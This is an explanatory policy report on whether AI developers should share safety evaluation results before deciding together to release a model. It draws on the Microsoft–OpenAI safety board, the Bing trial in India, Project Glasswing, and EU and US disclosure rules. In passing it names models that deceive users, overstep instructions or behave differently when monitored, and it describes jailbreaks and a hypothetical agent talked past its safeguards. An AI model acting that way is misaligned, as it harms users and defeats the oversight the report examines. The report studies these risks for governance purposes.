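# Sharing safety evaluation results among AI developers before a joint deployment decision

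## What is a joint deployment decision, and what could be shared before it?

A joint deployment decision is one that two or more companies make together to release an AI system, restrict who may use it, or hold it back. Usually a single company trains a model, tests it, weighs the results and decides on its own. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on how they do this, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Nine of the policies set capability levels at which the company must add protections, and a slightly different nine set conditions for stopping a release. Each company drew up its own levels and applies them to its own models.

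When companies decide together on a deployment, each has tests and judgements that the others have not seen, and has reasons to keep some of them to itself. Whether they should share this evidence before they commit depends first on what it consists of.

### What a developer knows about its own model

A developer is a company that trains AI models, not one that only uses or resells them. Some companies do both. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models and also trains its own. Developers test their models before release, and the outcome of each test is an evaluation result. The tests fall into three groups.

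Capability tests measure what a model can do for someone trying to get the most out of it, such as helping a beginner make a known pathogen or break into a computer network. According to METR, when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it looked at how much the model helped novices, how well it automated acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its users, overstepping its instructions, or acting differently when it detects monitoring. A model that can carry out an attack may never attempt one, or may attempt one in only a few of many runs.

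The remaining group concerns safeguards, the measures that limit harm from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and restrict access. A safeguard test shows whether these measures hold when someone tries to bypass them.

A developer cannot judge whether a release is acceptable from evaluation results alone. It also needs a risk analysis, which is an argument from those results and other facts to a judgement of how dangerous the release would be. The other facts include who will have access, how well the company guards the model against theft, and what a criminal could already do without it. Two developers can therefore agree on every test score and still disagree about the risk analysis. In its 2023 guidance *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government encouraged developers to assess risks thoroughly, set risk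 thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each threshold, and be ready to pause if those measures were not in place.

The public sees this information mostly through the system card, a document that the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and risk judgements. In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised comparable documents for its own models. The contents it listed are fairly typical: capabilities and limitations, system behaviour, intended and unsupported uses, and summarised results of red teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system misbehave). Microsoft said it would rely on OpenAI's cards for the OpenAI models that it sold. Business partners therefore already use system cards as evidence, though the developer chooses what goes into them.

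### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can test a model with or without its safeguards, and the two tests measure different things. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines the version without safeguards as one that refuses nothing. Companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so this version may not exist until the developer builds a "helpful-only" model for the test.

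Results from that version indicate how much harm an adversary could do after getting past the safeguards. An adversary could do so by writing prompts that trick the model into complying (jailbreaks), retraining it through the developer's own customisation service, or stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Results from the version with safeguards indicate what someone could do with the product as sold. The actual harm could be greater than either set of results indicates, because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do and new jailbreaks keep appearing after the tests are over.

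Bowen and colleagues combine the two kinds of result into four cases, each with its own consequence for release:

| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests find no dangerous capability | Probably safe to release, even with weights that anyone can download | May be safe to release, but the developer needs stronger safeguards before a more capable successor |
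| Tests find dangerous capability | May be safe behind a controlled interface, if the developer keeps the weights secure | No release in any form until the safeguards improve |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the scheme on four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with questions about hazardous chemistry that were mild enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be poisoner might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. o1 resembled GPT-4o on knowledge but Gemini on refusals, which shows how either measure alone can put a model in the wrong category.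 The results are weak evidence about products now on sale, since the models are old and the researchers call their cut-offs (60% correct, 20% compliance) arbitrary.

Some companies report a model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards as a single result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the company tests the model again after adding safeguards, to make sure that its capabilities now rate "low or medium". A model could earn that rating either because it knows little or because it knows a great deal but refuses well. The paper gives the company a quarter of the marks for showing that its measures suffice, and none for having an outsider check them.

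### Four forms of joint decision

Two companies may release a model together. The best-known example is Microsoft and OpenAI, which have a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that the board reviews models that reach capability thresholds the two companies defined together.

A developer may instead open a restricted model to a coalition of partners and keep it from everyone else. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, begun in April 2026, selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Those that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This is a joint decision only in a weak sense, because the developer alone decides whom to admit and each partner decides whether to use the model on its own code.

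Rivals could also agree on a common rule for releasing or withholding models while each continues to sell its own products. AI developers already cooperate a good deal, but there is no such rule on the public record. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, sourced to OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on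 Thursday* (2026), that meeting produced milestones, all of which a company can meet without knowing anything about the others' models: an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, then minimum internal standards and a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027.

The Paris declaration of November 2026 comes somewhat closer to a joint deployment decision. Its signatories write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies that signed, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit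 could not establish how the promises would be enforced. Non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, but the French presidency gave neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A promise to shut down one's own system in an emergency still falls short of a shared threshold for release. Schemes for coordinated pausing, in which all developers would stop once a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, would go further but are still proposals.

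Finally, several companies may build a system together. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with eight AI companies to do this. NVIDIA and Mistral AI develop a base model, the members contribute data, evaluations and expertise to its further training, and anyone will be able to download the result. On 1 December NVIDIA said it expected to release the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, in early 2027, so development is still under way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* questions whether the partners are really co-authors and suggests that NVIDIA is gathering support for open models in general. In its March announcement, NVIDIA described what each partner would contribute but did not explain who would judge whether the finished model was safe to publish. That judgement is especially important because nobody can recall the weights once they are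 public, and users can strip out the safeguards. The partners would therefore most need to see results from the version without safeguards.

### From a verdict to the model itself

The least a developer can share with a partner is whether its model crossed a threshold. This matters because companies act on such results. Microsoft, for example, says in its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it may deploy a model rated low or medium for a dangerous capability with appropriate safeguards, but that a high or critical rating leads to further review and added protections before deployment.

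The two sides may define the same word differently, however. METR quotes OpenAI's and Microsoft's definitions of "High" for chemical and biological weapons as of late 2025. OpenAI's definition covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Microsoft's covers roughly the same models, as well as any that help a doctoral-level expert develop and deliver a novel threat. Suppose OpenAI tested a model that helped experts develop a novel weapon but didn't help novices. OpenAI could truthfully report a result below High, unless the weapon was of the "highly dangerous" sort that it reserves for its top category. A partner that interpreted this result using Microsoft's definition would wrongly conclude that the model gave experts no meaningful help with novel weapons, and would skip the review that its own rules require.

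Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, scores show whether a model missed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin, and they let the partner apply its own threshold. Bowen and colleagues say developers should at least publish whether a model met a threshold fixed in advance, and suggest publishing raw scores as the better practice.

A score is hard to interpret without the test methods behind it. Bowen and colleagues found that models in Meta's published cybersecurity tests kept refusing requests even when they supposedly ran "without guardrails", so a poor result may have reflected refusals as much as inability. For biological and chemical risk, Meta stated only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, and did not make clear whether it had tested the model with or without safeguards. The scoring rules of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*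 (2023) offer a usable standard for how much detail about methods is enough. Outsiders must be able to obtain the test data or build a reasonable approximation of it, and must know the procedure well enough to resolve any discrepancy with the developer's results. The index acknowledges that the field has not agreed on how much detail this requires.

A partner that receives the full risk analysis sees the assumptions as well as the findings. For example, a developer may have judged a model acceptable because it expected to sell it only to vetted customers. A partner that plans to offer the same model to the general public would learn from the analysis, but not from a table of scores, that this argument no longer holds.

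Raw transcripts are step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a test. A partner can search them for failures that the testers had no category for, and check whether a low score came from refusal, a broken tool or real inability. Transcripts can also contain the instructions for causing harm that the test was meant to probe for, and they reveal a good deal about how the model works.

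Access to the model itself lets a partner run its own tests. This access ranges from ordinary use through an interface, to the ability to retrain the model, to possession of the weights. The version the partner receives also matters. Bowen and colleagues observed in 2025 that outside evaluators were mostly given models with the safeguards on, so nobody independent could check the developers' claims about the models without them. Even full access does not replace every lesser form of sharing, since a partner with the weights still cannot tell from them how well the developer protects its own copy.

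### Companies A, B and C

In an invented case, three developers, A, B and C, are about to launch a joint AI agent service. A customer describes a task, and the agent carries it out over many steps, on websites and inside the customer's computer systems. A's model does the planning, B's model writes and runs the code, and C supplies the safeguards meant to stop misuse. The service will carry all three names and will launch only if all three companies approve it.

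Each company has tested the assembled service separately and kept the results to itself. A tested capability and found that the agent can do more damage inside a network than anyone had expected. A is still willing to sign because it believes C's safeguards are sound. C has found a way to talk the agent past those safeguards, but considers this tolerable because, as far as it knows, the agent could not do much harm anyway. B tested behaviour and was satisfied, apart from a few runs that its staff cannot explain. If the companies exchanged only their verdicts, each would honestly report that the service was fit to launch. Yet A's and C's findings together put the service in the worst cell of the table above, where Bowen and colleagues would allow no release.

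The case favours openness, but a company that reads its partners' results also learns where their models are strong and weak, and A, B and C will still be competitors once the service is running. Must each of them see the others' evidence before signing, or would something less be enough?

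## How have companies made release decisions together so far?

Microsoft and OpenAI review models before release through the Deployment Safety Board, the closest real counterpart to the approval that A, B and C need. OpenAI develops its models on Microsoft's Azure computers and Microsoft builds them into its own products, so the same model can reach the public through either company. Microsoft has published a short account of how the board is meant to work. The public learned of its failures from former OpenAI employees and directors, some of whom testified in court in 2026, and from one admission by Microsoft.

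### The board on paper

According to Microsoft (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any regulation required such a review. A model that reaches one of their shared thresholds must be reviewed either before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which means building it into a product or service. The review includes finding out what the model can do. By October 2023, the companies had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

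Somebody has to test a model before anyone can know that it has reached a capability threshold. If only one company has tested it, the other depends on that company to notice that a review is due.

For the review, staff prepare detailed documents, drawing on Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. Microsoft says these documents record how the two organisations identified, measured and managed the risks, including through adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. Of the forms of sharing described earlier, this comes closest to handing over a risk analysis. It is unclear whether the board reads full test transcripts or only a summary.

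After a joint approval, Microsoft runs its own review before launch, testing the model as part of a finished product and checking whether the added safeguards work. Its Responsible AI Council, which sits above this review, brings senior leaders together on difficult questions. In 2023 the council's co-chairs were Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer.

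The chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine used GPT-4 among other models. Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the underlying model together, and a Microsoft team then tried to break the chatbot itself in repeated rounds before a limited preview. Other testers used it as ordinary customers would, to look for unintended harm. Microsoft also built automated measurements of jailbreaks, harmful content and unsupported answers, and reran them whenever the product changed. Its safeguards included content filters and a cap on the number of exchanges in a session, meant to stop long conversations from drifting.

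Much of this evidence came from inside Microsoft and concerns the chatbot, not the model. Microsoft does not say in its account of the tests whether OpenAI saw the product-level results before launch. This matters because a model can behave acceptably in its developer's tests but badly in a product with different instructions, a different conversation length and access to web pages.

Microsoft's description of the board also leaves out the thresholds, who sits on the board, how many members each company appoints, how they vote and what happens if they disagree. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI could veto the release of a Microsoft product that contained its model, or whether Microsoft could veto OpenAI's own releases.

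### The test in India

The first signs that Microsoft had tried out the chatbot early came from its users. In February 2023, shortly after the chatbot's public preview had produced a series of disturbing conversations, Fortune (2023) reported that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, had found a complaint on Microsoft's website, apparently filed in November 2022, that described similar behaviour. Schmidt inferred that Microsoft had tried the chatbot in India and Indonesia before bringing it to the United States. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first the Indian test or what it might have learned from users there.

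None of this showed whether the Indian version ran on an OpenAI model, or whether the safety board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made claims about both in a New York Times article in June 2024. According to the version in the NZ Herald, he complained that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave the Indian test as an example. In 2022, he said, Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

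Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. After the article came out, Microsoft withdrew the denial and confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, according to the updated Times text reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2024). Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run "a small flight", Microsoft's term for a trial on a limited group of users.

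Microsoft's reversal is the strongest evidence in this case, since the company had good reason to stand by its first answer. It establishes that the test took place and, according to the Times, that the board had not approved it. It is weaker support for Kokotajlo's further claim that the board did nothing afterwards. He was repeating what others had told him, and no board minutes are public.

Shaw mentioned a predecessor to the joint board, but Microsoft had told the UK government that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Both statements can be true if the companies began with a less formal review and later turned it into the board. In that case, it is unclear which body should have been told about the Indian test in 2022, and whether its rules clearly covered small trials. On a plain reading of Microsoft's 2023 description, the rules would have covered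 such trials, because a trial with real users in a Microsoft product is a downstream deployment of the model inside it.

The board lacked evidence about the model, in addition to the missing approval that accounts of the case often focus on. If Kokotajlo's account is right, its members learned how the model behaved with the public from complaints, after people had already been exposed to it. Microsoft had the model itself, the fullest access one company can give another, which allowed it to run the trial without asking. If Microsoft's own spokesman could not find out at first which model had been running, a joint board that relied on Microsoft to report its trials could easily have missed this one. A duty to share results before deployment needs some way to detect unreported deployments, such as a log of every product that calls the model.

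### The warning before Bing and the notice before ChatGPT

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times (2023), OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing inaccurate and strange responses might take time. After the launch, Bing gave such responses, and Microsoft then limited the chatbot's replies.

An important difference from the Indian test is that one partner here had relevant evidence and passed on its concern before the other committed. As far as the report shows, this did not affect the launch. If Shaw is right that a review body approved the early 2023 release, then it was formally approved while OpenAI had doubts. Perhaps the people who doubted were not the people who voted, or perhaps the body weighed the warning and decided that a limited preview was acceptable. Outsiders cannot choose between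 these guesses without a record of the decision. More sharing might not have helped, since Microsoft already knew what OpenAI feared but had no obligation to wait.

The same Journal report describes a failure in the opposite direction. According to Business Standard, OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, while Microsoft was starting to integrate OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. Others argued that Bing could benefit from what OpenAI learned about how the public used ChatGPT.

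That second argument has some merit as a safety policy. When one partner releases first and the other watches, the second can base its decision on evidence from real use, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. But the first partner's users bear the risk. The approach also works only if the second company is able to wait, and Microsoft's employees were worried about losing the public's attention. By then, OpenAI was both Microsoft's supplier and its competitor for the same users. Microsoft had invested billions to get early access to OpenAI's technology, so neither company could easily leave the partnership when they disagreed about timing.

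### What OpenAI's directors heard about approvals

A joint review can also fail if the people who rely on its verdicts receive inaccurate accounts of them. At OpenAI, those people included the non-profit's board of directors, which was separate from the Deployment Safety Board and had power over the chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey describes such a case in her book about OpenAI, based on insider accounts. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

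The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the Indian deployment one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had also complained about how Altman managed people. According to Hagey's account, the directors were also surprised that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. These other grievances make the dismissal weaker evidence that the safety board worked badly.

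Some of the people involved have since testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, brought in 2024 against Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk accused them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the trial opened in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026. On 7 May, Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded her team, testified that the organisation had moved from research towards products. As an example, she said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Tasha McCauley, a director when Altman was dismissed, testified about her concerns over him.

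On the Indian test, Campbell's testimony agrees with Kokotajlo's account and Microsoft's admission, and together they leave little doubt. The evidence about Altman's statements to the directors is weaker. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Murati said Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her and others. This supports a general doubt about his candour but does not establish what he told the directors about the three enhancements. The public still depends on Hagey's insiders for that claim.

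The courtroom setting also calls for some caution. Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell said that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, though she called this opinion speculative. Her comparison has no bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review in 2022, and she did not withdraw her testimony about that.

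If Hagey's account is accurate, a signed list of what the joint committee had approved, sent directly to the directors, would have been enough for them to discover the problem without any evaluation results. Such a list reveals almost nothing about how a model works, so the usual objection that sharing exposes secrets hardly applies. Instead, the directors received the committee's decisions from the chief executive, whose products were under review.

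### Does the board still operate?

The two companies' recent public descriptions of their safety processes give no clear answer. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the joint process to evolve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now moves a model from research to internal use by its employees and then to outside users. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors may oversee them. OpenAI also presents its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as a matter of meeting its own standards.

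OpenAI names no partner in that chain of review, which hints that the joint board may have closed. A second hint is that the two companies once defined their triggers together, but their published thresholds for chemical and biological weapons no longer matched in the definitions METR collected in late 2025. Neither fact proves that the board has closed. It could still review models before they enter Microsoft's products, under unpublished thresholds, while each company follows its own policy for everything else. But a partner or customer should not assume that a model Microsoft sells today has passed a joint review because GPT-4 did.

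### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic alone controls access to Claude Mythos Preview. The partners have no joint vote on whether Anthropic admits others or later offers the model more widely.

Organisations that joined in June had to meet security requirements, so Anthropic checked each partner before committing. These checks matter because a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and Anthropic needs to know that a partner will keep attackers from using its access. If a partner were careless, the harm would fall largely on third parties whose software the attacker then searched.

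A partner that is about to let a capable model read its code, and perhaps run programs on its systems, needs different evidence. It should want to know how often the model oversteps its instructions and what happens when it does. It can generate some of that evidence itself by starting with an isolated copy of one program, watching what the model does, and extending the model's access only if the results are acceptable. A partner can reasonably join with less evidence when its commitment is gradual and easy to withdraw. A, B and C cannot test in stages in the same way, since their service goes to customers on a single launch date.

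Partners who try the model themselves still need some disclosure from the developer. If the model misbehaves in one run out of several hundred, a single partner may never see it, while Anthropic is much better placed to notice because it runs its own tests and can observe many users. Partners also have reason to tell one another what they find, because several of them may depend on the same vulnerable component. They have to be careful about timing, since disclosing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers.

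Not all of the Glasswing partners compete with Anthropic, or with one another. An organisation that only wants to secure its software reveals little commercially valuable information about AI when it reports how the model performed. Choosing some firms and leaving out their competitors does raise a question of competition law, separate from safety. The Deployment Safety Board was closer to a decision among rivals, but there too most of the evidence concerned one company's models, and the other company was its investor and host. Neither arrangement required two developers to show each other the weaknesses of competing models before they could go ahead.

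## What are developers already bound to share with one another?

Competing developers have one agreement for telling each other about weaknesses in their models, but sharing under it is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in July 2023, announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. Laws in the European Union and some US states require developers to disclose evidence about their models, but most of it goes to regulators, customers or the public. A rival sees that evidence only if it is published or the rival is a customer.

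### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement after the Forum spent about a year defining its scope with members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (slipping corrupted examples into the training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and this category includes details of who might be behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as those related to biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

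The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the six participants in the exchange. It lists nine purposes for which a recipient may use what it learns, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations, preparing for incidents and writing internal safety policies. Most of the nine are explicitly limited to safety and security.

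The full agreement is reportedly not public, so outsiders know it only from the Forum's summaries. These say that it enables members to share, but mention no minimum contribution, no deadline and no penalty for a member that shares nothing.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this material has helped members make their models safer. It has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

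These claims are plausible but thinly supported. The Forum is describing its own success, gives no numbers, and does not name a model whose release changed because of something a rival shared. Jailbreaks are also the easiest thing for rivals to exchange, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and sharing it helps competitors fix a weakness without revealing much about the company's own technology. The fullest known exchange of results between rivals, in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, was a separate arrangement between the two companies.

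In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to exchange information about competitors, chiefly in China, that copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. The report suggests that American rivals can cooperate when they are all losing something to the same outsiders. It is weaker evidence that they would share the results of a failed safety test, because a company that reports being copied does not reveal a weakness that its partners could use against it in the market.

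### Would the agreement cover a partner's full results?

Suppose A, B and C, the three invented developers about to launch an agent service together, were all members of the Forum. The agreement would clearly cover both C's way of talking the agent past its safeguards, which is a vulnerability, and A's discovery that the agent can do unexpected damage inside a network, which is a capability of concern.

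B's case is harder. Its staff cannot explain a few runs, which might show a dangerous kind of autonomy, a flaw or a broken test. Under a narrow reading, B could not share those runs until it knew which, even though a partner might be able to explain them.

A complete set of pre-release results would also include many tests that found nothing alarming. A finding that a model performs poorly on hazardous biology does not describe a flaw, a threat or a capability of concern. A partner still needs that finding because, in Bowen and colleagues' scheme, a model with weak safeguards may be safe to release only if it lacks dangerous capabilities. The risk analysis fits these three categories even less well, since some of the facts behind it are commercial.

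C could certainly use A's finding to strengthen its safeguards, but it is less clear whether all three companies could use the shared evidence to decide on a commercial launch. None of the nine permitted purposes in the Frontier Model Forum brief mentions a release decision. The closest is the use of shared information for internal policies, governance frameworks and compliance procedures related to safety. One lawyer could argue that a release review is such a procedure, and another that a decision three companies take together is not "internal".

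The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that broad mandates flood participants with information that has no clear bearing on their decisions, while the people who most need a particular warning may never get it. This is a good argument for limiting a standing exchange among six companies with no common project. It is weaker before a joint launch, when there are few recipients and each knows exactly why it wants the results.

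Members also decide when to share. A could lawfully tell C about the network tests a week after launch, or never. The agreement would give A, B and C a ready channel for their most urgent findings, but they would need their own contract to require anyone to use it before signing. A partner outside the Forum could not use the channel, since sharing is still restricted to members. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

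### What EU law gives a company that builds on a model

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and it gives some companies a right to information about another company's model. Article 53(1)(b) covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The provider of such a model must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to any company that intends to integrate the model into its own AI system. The documentation must enable that company to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet its own duties under the Act.

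At a minimum, Annex XII requires the provider to describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats. The provider must also describe the tools needed for integration and the type and origin of the training and testing data.

Evaluation results are not on that list, so the Act does not expressly entitle a company building a product on a model to see them. Annex XI does require providers of models with "systemic risk" to document their evaluation methods and results for the authorities, along with their adversarial testing where applicable. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. Under Article 53(1)(a), national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, can request this documentation. Article 55 also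 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A partner could still argue that it is owed more than the minimum. A provider that knows its model is unusually good at breaking into networks, and leaves this out, has hardly given the partner a good understanding of the model's capabilities. The provider could answer that it has supplied everything in Annex XII and that Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Its position is weakest when the omitted fact is a danger, because it can usually describe a danger broadly without explaining how the model works.

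The Act would help A, B and C only partly. A's and B's models both go into the service, so A and B each owe documentation to whichever company counts as the service's provider. C supplies safeguards, and if these are not a general-purpose model, Article 53 requires nothing from C. All three companies also made their worrying findings while testing the assembled service, but Article 53 concerns each model by itself.

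Under Article 53(2), a provider also does not have to document a model for other companies if it releases the model under a free and open licence and publishes the weights, unless the model has systemic risk. The reasoning for the exemption is that users can examine an open model themselves. A coalition such as NVIDIA's, which plans to let anyone download its model, could fall under it. But a partner that must approve publication needs the evidence beforehand, and under the exemption the provider has no duty to supply it.

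Article 25(4) requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This duty could apply to C, because a safeguard is a component. It could also cover evaluation results, if the provider could not do its own risk management without them. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply. A general agent service might never fall under them, depending on the uses for which the companies offer it.

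The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The EU code of practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

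Under the transparency chapter, when a company that builds on a model needs further information to understand it or to comply with the Act, the signatory should normally provide it within 14 days. The safety and security chapter requires a much fuller document, the model report, which contains the risk analysis, the evaluation results and the developer's reasons for considering the release acceptable. The developer sends this report to the AI Office, usually by the time the model reaches the market, and publishes a summary where this is necessary for dealing with the risks.

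Cooperation between signatories appears only in the chapter's recitals, the introductory statements of principle. The signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure there, and acknowledge that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk. Recitals guide how the commitments are read but do not create new ones. The example given also concerns methods, and two developers could run identical tests with the same software without sharing any results with each other.

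The code gives developers one practical incentive to look at a rival's evidence. A signatory may do less assessment work if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a "reference model" that has already been through the process. The reference model can belong to another developer, but the signatory must know enough about its capabilities, behaviour and safeguards to make the comparison. Developers normally know that much only about their own models. A partner willing to share this information could save a signatory some work, so sharing has modest commercial value even outside a joint launch.

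### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Before or when they release each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. These documents are public, so a rival or partner learns no more from them than any other reader. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, which are often what a partner would most like to see.

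The state receives more. Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Under Section 22757.13, developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents each year. Competitors could learn from this what kinds of incidents occur, but not whose models were involved.

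SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models. The wording does not obviously exclude what a developer tells another company in private, so it may give some protection to a partner relying on a verdict or a summary. But the state attorney general enforces the Act, and a misled partner would have to seek compensation under its contract. The prohibition also does not create a duty to volunteer results, so withholding them is safer for a developer than misstating them.

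New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it largely follows the Californian model of published frameworks and reports, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The disclosures again go to the public and the regulator. Illinois lawmakers took up frontier AI bills in 2026 that also rely on published safety documents.

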